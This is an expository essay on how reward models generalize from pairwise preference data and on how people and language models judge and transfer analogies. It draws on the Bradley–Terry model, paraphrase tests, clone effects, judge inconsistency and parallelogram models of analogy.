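*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) derives the same equation. The new response's reward rises if its dot product with the chosen response is higher than its dot product with the rejected one. If the weights start at zero, its final reward is the sum of all these changes during training. In this type of model, similarity to past cases fully determines the reward, as long as similarity means the dot product and the past cases include rejected responses as well as chosen ones.

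### What one comparison teaches

Any feature that has the same value in both responses disappears when we subtract one vector from the other. Suppose the first entry of a response's vector is 1 if the response is correct, and the second is 1 if it is polite. Someone prefers a correct, polite response (1, 1) to a correct, blunt one (1, 0). The difference is (0, 1), so the model learns to reward politeness from this comparison but learns nothing about correctness, even if the person cares far more about correctness.

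Now suppose that the same polite, correct response had instead beaten a polite but wrong one, (0, 1). The difference would be (1, 0), and only correctness would gain. The table shows how much the reward of each new response rises in the two cases, with weights that start at zero and a step size of 1:

| New response | Rejected response was blunt | Rejected response was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and blunt | 0 | 0.5 |
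| Wrong and polite | 0.5 | 0 |
| Correct and polite | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Wrong and blunt | 0 | 0 |

The correct, blunt response and the wrong, polite one each have a dot product of 1 with the chosen response, so similarity to the chosen response alone can't explain why only one of them gains reward. The rejected response determines which features make later responses count as similar to the chosen one.

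This resembles the diagnosticity effect, in which a feature counts more when it helps sort the items in view. The resemblance is only an analogy, because Tversky's claim was about how similar things seem to people, whereas the cancellation comes from how training adjusts weights and leaves the dot products between responses unchanged. The cancellation is therefore not evidence for diagnosticity, nor is the weak evidence for diagnosticity in people a reason to doubt it.

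A comparison can also reward unintended features. If the polite response is also longer, the difference between the responses includes length, so the reward will increase for long, blunt responses as well as short, polite ones. Only other comparisons, in which the more polite response isn't also the longer one, can correct this. In a real network, the directions for politeness and correctness may not be at right angles, in which case rewarding one changes the reward for the other. Developers also often train the whole network, which changes the vectors.

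### Responses with the same meaning

Paraphrases are a good test of whether similarity guides these models, because a paraphrase changes the words but keeps the meaning. Razin and colleagues used them to compare two types of reward model. An explicit reward model, the kind described above, applies weights to a vector. An implicit one has no separate weights, and its reward depends on how much more probable the response has become under the language model since training began.

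Researchers wrote four responses that agreed with a statement and four that disagreed, then trained explicit and implicit reward models, built from four small language models, to prefer agreement. Both types ranked these responses perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit models were right every time, while the implicit models were right about 2% of the time. Their analysis suggests this is because training an implicit model raises the probability of particular words, which can lower the probability of other words that mean the same. The explicit models depend on vectors, which are similar for responses with similar meanings.

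This result is directly relevant to similarity because the equation predicts it, but the case is very easy. The responses differed in only one respect that mattered, so "both express agreement" would explain the generalization as well as "the vectors are similar" does. When Razin and colleagues trained models on a large set of ordinary chat responses, the explicit models lost some accuracy on paraphrases and translations but still did better than the implicit models. On mathematics and code, which were further from the training data, the implicit models did as well or better.

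Leading reward models are less reliable than this experiment might suggest. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) changed the items of a standard test in 28 ways that should not affect which response is better, such as paraphrasing them, adding typos or putting quotation marks around the text. The accuracy of ten top-ranked models fell substantially, sometimes to below chance. In the test's mathematics items, the right answer always appeared in a box and the wrong one under a heading. Swapping the two formats reduced accuracy from over 95% to 73% in one case. This error would follow from the cancellation equation if the models had learned from pairs with the same pattern, but the drop in accuracy doesn't show where they learned the pattern.

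Typos and swapped formats only show a bias, since they don't test which responses a model treats as alike. The paraphrases do test this. In a reward model that Wu and colleagues trained themselves, paraphrasing cost between 5 and 12 percentage points, depending on the category. They then trained another version with a penalty for scoring a response and its paraphrase differently:

| Category | Original items, standard | Original items, with penalty | Changed items, standard | Changed items, with penalty |
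|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 90.5% | 78.3% | 82.6% |
| Difficult chat | 70.6% | 66.4% | 54.1% | 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% | 78.9% | 75.3% | 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 84.9% | 65.9% | 69.1% |

The penalty also helped with kinds of change the models had not seen in training, so teaching a model to treat some responses as equivalent does affect how it generalizes. But the penalty made the models less accurate on the original items and, in the case of safety, on the changed items too. These models learned from scores for single responses instead of comparisons, so the cancellation doesn't apply to them.

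### Length, framing and word frequency

Length is the best-known example of a feature that reward models learn because it often differs between chosen and rejected responses. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) compared four models as judges and found that three preferred longer responses, but the fourth, Skywork, did not. This bias alone tells us little about similarity. Connecting the two would require showing that the model had learned from pairs in which the better response was usually longer.

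The wording of the prompt can change which differences between responses affect the reward most. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten reward models score every word and word fragment in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Each vocabulary had about 128,000 or 256,000 entries. They compared the scores with published ratings of how positive or negative words are. In eight models, the reward rose more steeply with sentiment among positive words than among negative ones. When they asked for the worst thing instead, the pattern reversed on average, but only five of the ten models showed the reversal.

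Christian and colleagues compare this result to how people attend more to an option's good points when they choose and to its bad points when they reject. The finding suggests that the context of the question affects how much weight a feature gets. But some of the change is correct, because someone looking for the worst thing needs to distinguish the bad from the very bad. The models also gave some words, such as "depends", high scores for both the best and the worst thing, so asking for the worst thing did not just reverse the ranking.

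Common words also got higher rewards. When the prompt asked for the best thing, this was true of all ten models, but of only two after Christian and colleagues accounted for how positive the words were. When the prompt asked for the worst thing, the same adjustment raised the number from seven to eight. This bias, like the effects of word frequency in word association, could be mistaken for an effect of similarity. One-word answers also differ from the responses reward models normally train on.

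Reward models don't seem to follow explicitly stated preferences well. Zhou and Li (2026), in *RMGAP*, rewrote prompts to convey different preferences, added two paraphrases of each, and tested 24 reward models. The best model picked the right response from several only 49.27% of the time. This is evidence about the effect of context, since the best response depends on the stated preference, but it doesn't show whether the models misjudged which responses were alike or ignored the preference.

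### Near-duplicates and the other options

The Bradley–Terry model gives each response a single reward, whatever the alternatives are. With three or more options it becomes a softmax over the rewards, so the ratio between the probabilities of choosing any two responses is the same in every set that contains both. Economists call this assumption independence of irrelevant alternatives.

*RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the problem with guesses about someone's favourite pet. If half of people like dogs best and half like cats best, "dog" and "cat" should each get half of the choices. Adding "feline" should take choices only from "cat", because the two words are substitutes, and leave "dog" with half. The Bradley–Terry model instead predicts a third for each, even though people's preferences between dogs and cats haven't changed.

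The error can reverse which kind of response a reward model scores higher. Suppose 60% of people like informative responses and 40% like short ones. If people choose from two informative responses and one short one, each informative response is chosen 30% of the time and the short one 40%. To match these figures, the model has to score the short response higher than each informative one by ln(0.4/0.3), or 0.29. If people choose between one response of each kind, the model has to score the informative one higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41.

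Xu and colleagues produced this reversal in a small language model. They used GPT-4 to simulate people who preferred the more informative responses about 70% of the time. A reward model trained on pairs ranked new responses correctly about 70% of the time. When each question instead offered three informative responses and one concise one, accuracy fell below 50%. The experiment used a single prompt and no human judges, but the arithmetic behind the reversal doesn't depend on either.

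Most developers ask people to compare two responses at a time, which avoids this error. Near-duplicates can still distort the rewards when developers pool comparisons. Suppose 40% of people rank response A first, a slightly worse copy of A second, and response B third. The other 60% rank B first, A second, and the copy third. If the data contain only comparisons of A with B, B correctly gets the higher reward. Now suppose all three pairs appear equally often. A always beats its copy and beats B 40% of the time, while B beats each of them 60% of the time. Bradley–Terry ranks the responses by their total wins, so A comes first because its win rates add up to 1.4 and B's add up to 1.2. The fitted formula predicts that 58% of people prefer A to B, although only 40% do.

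*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) reports a simulation in which the trained model nearly always produced the majority's favourite when the data covered two options, but nearly always produced the other one after a third option was added. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, prove that standard training is vulnerable to near-duplicate responses and propose giving each response a weight based on its similarity to the others. This method needs a measure of similarity, so someone has to decide, before the model has learned what people value, which differences between responses matter.

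In these examples, each person has a fixed ranking. Choices are harder to fit with Bradley–Terry if a person's weighting of features depends on the pair, as it did when people's choices between shapes formed a loop. If people prefer response A to B, B to C, and C to A, the three differences between the responses' vectors add up to zero. When the weights start at zero and training uses all three comparisons together, the changes to the weights cancel and the model learns nothing, even though people may have had a clear reason for every choice.

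Language models, which developers increasingly use in place of human judges, are also somewhat affected by which options they are given. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, had twelve models choose between investments described by their expected return and risk. Adding a third investment that was clearly worse could change how strongly a model preferred one of the original two to the other, but the order of those two stayed fairly stable. If the same happens with written responses, a model's comparison of two responses will depend on which others are shown with them.

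### Order effects and loops in model judges

A standard reward model scores each response separately, so the order of the two responses can't affect the scores. Order can affect a language model that reads both responses and picks a winner. In *JEV versus LLMs* (2026), a model judge called JEV compared 27,367 pairs of statements in both orders. Swapping the order changed the winner in about 9% of all pairs, including 37% of the pairs JEV was least certain about and none of the 12,103 it was most certain about. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) cites earlier studies that found the same pattern, with order effects and preference loops concentrated among responses of similar quality.

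A judge with position bias favors a response because of where it appears in the order, which doesn't show that the judge's similarity judgments are asymmetric. If developers randomize the order of the responses, the bias mostly adds noise to the reward model's training, because each feature is as likely to gain from it as to lose. But if one kind of response usually comes first, the reward model learns to score that kind too high or too low.

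Loops are more informative because no single reward can produce them. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) tested models' judgments of long answers for loops and found them in 4.7% of the testable cases for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama 4 and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5. Some loops will arise by chance when a judge finds responses about equally good, so these rates alone don't refute Bradley–Terry.

Ford, Bahk and colleagues published a stricter test in August 2026, in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*. They gave six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, a description of what a person wanted from a flight, apartment or hotel, and asked how much the price of one offer would have to change to make it as attractive as another. Suppose a model values a second flight at $40 more than the first, and a third at $30 more than the second. If one fixed value for each flight explains the answers,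 the model should value the third at $70 more than the first.

With 15 answers to each question, the direct answer differed reliably from the sum in 6% to 69% of comparisons, depending on the model. Models did worse when Ford and colleagues compared these answers with the most the person would pay for each item separately, failing 42% to 88% of comparisons. Reversals of preference were much rarer, at no more than 4% in the first test and 2% to 13% in the second. The results cast more doubt on the size of the differences in value than on the order of the values. The order is enough for some purposes, and Sun and Shen (2024) argue in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that a reward model only has to rank responses correctly.

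The Bradley–Terry model makes the same assumption, that differences in reward add up, although Ford and colleagues tested neither reward models nor similarity. The model also implies that a judge who prefers A to B 70% of the time and B to C 60% of the time will prefer A to C at least 70% of the time. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested this rule on seven open language models. Each model compared every pair of 50 items in each of four tasks, such as judging jokes and moral dilemmas. The models broke the rule more than random variation around a single ranking would explain, even when the wording and order of the prompt stayed the same.

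Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model holds several consistent rankings and switches between them from answer to answer. Several rankings often predicted the choices better than a single one did. This can't be the whole explanation, because the method found just one ranking for Gemma 4 31B on three of the four tasks, and that model broke the rule as well. Another possibility, which they mention but don't pursue, is that the model compares items on several dimensions, and which dimensions matter depends on what an item is paired with. That would connect the loops to similarity, but their data don't separate it from other causes.

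### A missing test of asymmetry

No published study appears to have tested whether asymmetric similarity leads to errors in rewards, but the equation can help identify where such errors might occur. For example, a short answer could be represented as (1, 0) and a longer one that adds a list of sources as (1, 1). If the short answer beats an answer at (0, 0), one training step with the earlier settings raises the rewards of both the short and the long answer by 0.5. If the long answer beats the answer at (0, 0) instead, the step raises the long answer's reward by 1 and the short answer's by 0.5.

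The short answer thus passes on all of its gain to the long one, while the long answer passes on only half of its gain to the short one. Although the dot product itself is symmetric, this transfer has the same asymmetry as Tversky's ratio model when only the subject's distinctive features count. The asymmetry could cause an error if the long answer's sources are invented. A model that has learned to reward the short answer would reward the long one equally, because nothing in the comparison penalized invented sources.

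A test could use several hundred such pairs, along with pairs in which neither answer contains the other:

1. Separate groups of people rate how similar the first answer is to the second, and the second to the first.
2. Researchers train one copy of a reward model to prefer the first answer to a poor alternative, and another copy to prefer the second answer to the same alternative. They stop when the trained answer has gained the same amount in both copies.
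3. They measure how much the other answer has gained in each copy.
4. People say whether they prefer that other answer to the alternative, which shows whether the gain was an error.

If asymmetry in similarity matters, the errors should be larger when the trained answer is the one people find more similar to the other. The analysis would have to account for dot products, vector lengths and word counts, since any of these could produce the same pattern. Repeating the test with a different rejected response would show whether the direction of the errors depends on the two answers or on the features that the rejected response cancels.

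## Learning from analogy

A simple reward model learns from the difference between two responses, and the best-known mathematical model of analogy also works with differences. An analogy compares relations. A kitten is to a cat as a chick is to a chicken, because kittens are young cats and chicks are young chickens, even though kittens and chicks don't look much alike. People's ratings of how similar two relations are can depend on which relation they see first. Direction matters even more when people learn from an analogy, because they use a case they understand to work out one they don't.

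### The parallelogram model

In 1973 the psychologists David Rumelhart and Adele Abrahamson proposed that a relation between two things is the difference between their vectors. To complete "A is to B as C is to what?", a person takes the step from A to B and applies it to C:

D = B − A + C

Let the first entry of a vector stand for the kind of animal and the second for its age, with kitten at (1, 1), cat at (1, 4) and chick at (5, 1). The predicted answer is

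(1, 4) − (1, 1) + (5, 1) = (5, 4)

These four points form a parallelogram. The model's answer is the word closest to the predicted point, which is "chicken" if chicken is at (6, 4).

The rule can return a word that is already in the question. If cat were at (1, 2), the prediction would be (5, 2), and the closest word would be "chick". Tal Linzen showed in 2016 that this happens often with real word vectors, so programs produce the familiar answers only because they exclude the three words in the question.

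The same idea gives a measure of relational similarity, the cosine between B − A and D − C. The difference is (0, 3) for kitten and cat and (1, 3) for chick and chicken, so the cosine is 0.95. Swapping the two pairs doesn't change the cosine, because the dot product is 0 × 1 + 3 × 3 = 9 in either order. Relational similarity measured this way is therefore symmetric, just as the cosine between two word vectors is.

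### Asymmetric ratings of relations

In *Evaluating vector-space models of analogy*, Chen, Peterson and Griffiths (2017) tested whether people's ratings have this symmetry. They recruited 1,102 people online and excluded 99 who failed attention checks. Each participant rated 50 comparisons from a set of 500. For each comparison, participants saw one word pair and thought about how its words were related, then saw a second pair and rated the similarity of the two relations from 1 to 7. Other participants saw the same pairs in the opposite order, so each comparison received about 50 ratings in each order.

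The order made a significant difference in 77 of the 500 comparisons, when chance alone would produce about 25. So at least about a tenth of the comparisons were probably asymmetric, and the true share could be higher, since 50 ratings per order are too few to detect small differences. In one case, the average rating was 4.76 when angry:smile came before exhausted:run and 2.36 when it came after. That gap is far larger than those found for countries, but it is one of the most striking of 500 results, so chance has probably exaggerated it.

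Chen and colleagues suggest that the first pair in an analogy determines which relation people look for in the second. The pairs angry:smile and exhausted:run share a relation, since anger makes people unwilling to smile and exhaustion makes them unwilling to run. But someone who sees exhausted:run first may think the relation is that running makes people exhausted, which doesn't fit angry:smile because smiling doesn't make people angry.

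Tversky's ratio model can describe this asymmetry if the features are relations. Suppose that angry:smile has one relation ("doesn't want to") and exhausted:run has two ("doesn't want to" and "results from"). If only the first pair's distinctive relations count, the similarity is 1/1 when angry:smile comes first and 1/2 when exhausted:run comes first. Difference vectors can't describe it, because exhausted:run has only one, whichever relation the reader has in mind.

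In another experiment, Chen and colleagues looked for violations of the triangle inequality, using 12 sets of three word pairs that they expected to produce them. One set was nurse:patient, mother:baby and frog:tadpole. A mother cares for her baby, as a nurse does for a patient, and is its parent, as a frog is a tadpole's, but nurse:patient and frog:tadpole share neither relation. The 60 people who passed the attention check, out of 71 recruited, each rated one analogy from every set. The two kinds of analogy that included the middle pair averaged 5.44 and 5.43 out of 7, and the kind that left it out averaged 2.99.

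The scores from word2vec and GloVe, two older sets of word vectors, did not differ significantly between the three kinds of analogy. Geometry explains only part of this failure. If two of the cosines are 0.87 (angles of 30 degrees), the third angle can be at most 60 degrees, so the third cosine must be at least 0.5. But if the first two cosines are 0.5, the third can be as low as −0.5. The inequality therefore rules out the human pattern only when the first two analogies are very close. A different set of vectors might come nearer to people's ratings, but no set could produce the effect of order with a plain cosine.

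Difference vectors also suit some relations better than others. Chen and colleagues collected ratings of thousands of comparisons, covering ten types of relation, from 823 people and kept the data from 665. The cosine predicted the ratings best for pairs of a worker and a tool, such as farmer:tractor, and failed for synonyms and opposites. The failure for opposites is understandable, because old and young differ in age while happy and sad differ in mood, so the two pairs' difference vectors may be at right angles.

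### Completing analogies

Rating an analogy is easier than thinking of one. In *Parallelograms revisited*, Peterson, Chen and Griffiths (2020) asked 486 people to complete analogies such as "answer is to riddle as key is to what?" Across three experiments, they collected about 30 answers to each of 858 questions. They then ranked two to three million words by how well each fitted the parallelogram model and checked how high people's answers ranked.

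A much simpler rule predicted people's answers slightly better than the parallelogram model. It ignores the first two words of the analogy and ranks every word by its similarity to the third. Where the two rules ranked a human answer differently, the simple rule ranked it higher 54% of the time with word2vec and 57% with GloVe. The parallelogram model was about as good at predicting the most common answers, but worse at predicting the rest. Peterson and colleagues note that people who felt rushed or confused might have relied on similarity between words because it is easier to judge.

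The parallelogram could therefore describe well what makes an analogy good, even if it poorly describes how people produce analogies. Liu, Marjieh and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy*, tested this by giving 846 of the questions to six language models, including GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.1. They recruited 390 people to rate completions by people and models on a scale from 1 to 7.

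The raters slightly preferred the models' answers to people's. GPT-5-mini had the largest advantage, at 0.18 points, and one of the six models had no significant advantage. The advantage was larger on questions where the models' answers fitted the parallelogram better than people's did, as measured with GloVe vectors, and where the models used rarer words. It wasn't larger where the models' answers were more similar to the third word.

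When Liu and colleagues compared only the most common answers, the advantage disappeared, and two models did slightly worse than people. The most common answer made up 64% of people's responses and 85% of the models'. That difference alone could produce the advantage. If the most common answer scored 5.5 and every other answer 4.6, for both people and models, people would average 5.18 and the models 5.37. The sampling settings for four of the models also cut off the least likely answers, but this can't fully explain the advantage, because the two OpenAI models ran on their default settings and had the largest advantages.

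Even among the most common answers, people gave higher ratings to those that fitted the parallelogram better. This supports the parallelogram model, but only modestly. Liu and colleagues adjusted the GloVe vectors to fit the parallelogram more closely, using word pairs that were not in the test, and the correlation between fit and ratings rose from 0.16 to 0.24. A correlation of 0.24 accounts for about 6% of the variation in ratings. Parallelograms in the language models' internal vectors predicted the ratings less well than those in GloVe, so the language models probably don't produce their answers by this arithmetic.

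The results don't resolve the objection about symmetry. Raters always judged how similar the second relation was to the first, so the study couldn't detect an effect of order.

### Relations in similarity and difference judgments

How much people rely on relations also depends on the question. In *Cognitive complexity explains processing asymmetry in judgments of similarity versus difference*, Ichien, Lin and colleagues (2024) showed 184 students a standard and two options. For the standard bee:hive, for example, one option was plane:airport, which shares its relation, and the other was butterfly:wing, whose words are closer in meaning to "bee" and "hive". Some students had to pick the option more similar to the standard, and others the more different one.

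Students who judged similarity picked the option with the shared relation, such as plane:airport, 61% of the time, and students who judged difference picked it 62% of the time. If difference were just the reverse of similarity, the two percentages would add up to 100. Students relied more on relations when they judged similarity, and more on the individual words or shapes when they judged difference.

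Tversky's contrast model could explain this by giving shared features more weight in judgments of similarity. Ichien and colleagues propose instead that relations take more effort to process than features, and that judging difference takes more effort than judging similarity, so people asked about difference tend to leave relations out. Results on questions with a clear answer support their proposal. When the answer depended on a relation, people were 81% accurate for similarity and 69% for difference, but when it depended on features, they were 84% accurate for both. If people judging difference gave less weight to everything shared, they should have been less accurate on both kinds of question.

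A second experiment, with 129 students, used stories. In the standard story, a hunter shoots at a hawk and misses, the hawk offers the hunter feathers, and the hunter promises never to shoot at hawks again. In one option, a country offers computers to a neighbour whose missiles have missed, and in another, an eagle's gift of feathers to a sportsman ends badly. The students again relied more on relations when they judged similarity. Ichien and colleagues predicted that this gap would shrink if people read each story before comparing them, and they report that the results supported their explanation.

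This may affect the odd-one-out choices that researchers use to compare models with people. Picking the item least like the other two seems like a judgment of difference, so these choices may depend less on relations than choices of the most similar pair would. Ichien and colleagues didn't test the odd-one-out task.

### From base to target

When people learn from an analogy, they apply what they know about a familiar case, the base, to a less familiar one, the target. In the structural alignment that Gentner and Medina describe, people match the structure of the two cases. If a fact belongs to the matched structure in the base but is missing from the target, they guess that it is true of the target too.

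An analogy can teach more in one direction than in the other, even when the matching is symmetric. In an example from *Assessing the Effect of Cross-Domain Mapping on Creativity* (Liu, Dubova and colleagues, 2026), a city planner compares traffic with the circulation of blood. Suppose the planner knows six connected facts about circulation and three about traffic, and all three traffic facts have a match. The three unmatched facts about circulation can then suggest new ideas about traffic, such as one-way "valves" that stop traffic flowing back, or many small routes that reach side streets as capillaries reach tissue. Going from traffic to circulation yields no new ideas, because no traffic facts are left unmatched. The number of matches is three in both directions, so a symmetric measure would not capture this difference.

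Gentner and Medina contrast analogies with "mere-appearance" matches, such as a planet and a round ball, which share features of objects but no relations. People learn almost nothing new from such matches, yet tend to think of them first. Someone who has read the story about the hawk is more likely to be reminded of it by another story about a bird and a hunter than by one about two countries, even though people consider the story about countries a sounder match. Expertise seems to help people notice shared relations. When asked what a floating balloon is like, novices tended to name other things in the air, such as a kite, while geoscientists named other cases of something less dense rising, such as warm water in a cold sea.

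Comparing several examples can also teach a relation that no single example teaches. According to Gentner and Medina, comparison keeps the shared relations and replaces the particular objects with variables, which can eventually produce a rule. They report that comparing two cases with similar objects makes it easier to match relations later between cases with different objects. A learner may therefore do better to start with examples whose objects are similar.

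The simple reward model also extends relations to new cases. Subtracting the change in one new response's reward from the change in another's shows how a single comparison affects the model's preference between a new response D and a new response C. The effect is proportional to

[φ(chosen) − φ(rejected)] · [φ(D) − φ(C)]

This is the parallelogram measure without the division by lengths, and it is why the preference for politeness in the earlier example carried over from correct responses to wrong ones. But the reward model has no base or target. If the weights start at zero, a training step on either pair of responses changes the preference within the other pair by the same amount.

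### How the example fixes the relation

A single example usually fits several relations. Suppose someone sees only the example mother:baby and must decide whether a cuckoo and its chick have the same relation. A cuckoo is its chick's parent but leaves other birds to care for it, so one example isn't enough to decide. Adding nurse:patient suggests that the relation is care, which would exclude the cuckoo, while adding frog:tadpole instead suggests that it is parentage, which would include it.

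The choice of examples also matters for language models that learn from examples in a prompt. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) compared examples that fit several rules with examples that pointed more clearly to one. On two tasks, models saw two, four or eight examples and then answered a new case. The clearer examples gave higher accuracy on both tasks, and the gap generally grew with more examples, so adding examples is of limited use if they all fit the same set of rules.

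Lee, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Curious Case of Analogies*, found a similar dependence in small models with up to 14 billion parameters. A typical question was "Persuasion is to Jane Austen as 1984 is to", where the answer is George Orwell. They removed questions for which a model lacked the facts, and questions it could answer without the first pair, since a strong link between "1984" and "Orwell" would be enough. When a model failed, replacing the first pair with one from an analogy it had solved changed the outcome in up to 38.4% of cases. In many of the other cases, the model seemed to encode the relation but not apply it to the new item, a step that Lee and colleagues say people usually find easy.

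### Surface and relational transfer in language models

Liu, Dubova and colleagues tested what people and models carry over from an example. Seventy people and seven language models, including o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, received everyday products, each paired with a random source of inspiration, such as a car with a pickle. They had to describe a property of the source and turn it into a new feature of the product. This gave 700 ideas from people and 700 from models. The first author scored every idea from 1 (copies only appearance) to 5 (carries over only a mechanism or a way of organizing something).

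People's ideas were mostly near the surface end of the scale, and the models' ideas were mostly near the other end. Given the pickle, many people proposed a car with bumpy green paint, while a model proposed capsules of brine that seal scratches. Given a cactus, people proposed a backpack with thorns, and a model proposed one that collects water from the air. Among the human ideas, a separate group of raters judged the higher-scoring ones more useful.

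The study doesn't show that people can't transfer relations. The instructions allowed any property of the source, so a green car was a legitimate answer. The scores also depend on one person's judgment, and some cases are debatable. For example, the thorns on the backpack were there to deter thieves, which is much the same purpose they serve on a cactus. A vocabulary check was consistent with the scores. People used more words related to the senses and actions than the models did, but the difference was tiny (3.11 against 3.07).

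Recognizing a shared relation among misleading alternatives is a different skill, and models vary widely in it. McGovern, Craig and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Know More Than They Say*, gave models a story and 20 others to score, some of which illustrated the same proverb as the first. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored a matching story above a non-matching one 89% of the time. Two small Llama models did so 49% and 45% of the time, no better than guessing. Some of the matching stories also resembled the first story on the surface, so the 89% doesn't come entirely from recognizing relations.

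Models can also get the right answer by staying close to a similar example. In *MIRAGE* (2024), by Li, Cao and colleagues, models saw five lists of numbers before and after a hidden rule changed them. In the simplest version, GPT-4o gave the right answer for a new list 68% of the time but could state the rule only 41% of the time. Models did better when one of the examples was close to the new list. For instance, knowing that [3, 3, 7] becomes [10, 10, 7] helps with [3, 4, 7], which becomes [11, 11, 7]. This benefit suggests that the models relied partly on surface likeness, though a model might also follow a rule that it can't state, as people do with grammar. The models tested are now two years old.

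A model may represent a relation abstractly but not use that representation when it answers. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) studied the internal vectors that drive a model's performance when it learns from examples in a prompt. For the same concept, the vectors from open-ended and multiple-choice questions were nearly at right angles. The models also had vectors that represented the concept similarly in both formats, but these vectors did not drive the answers.
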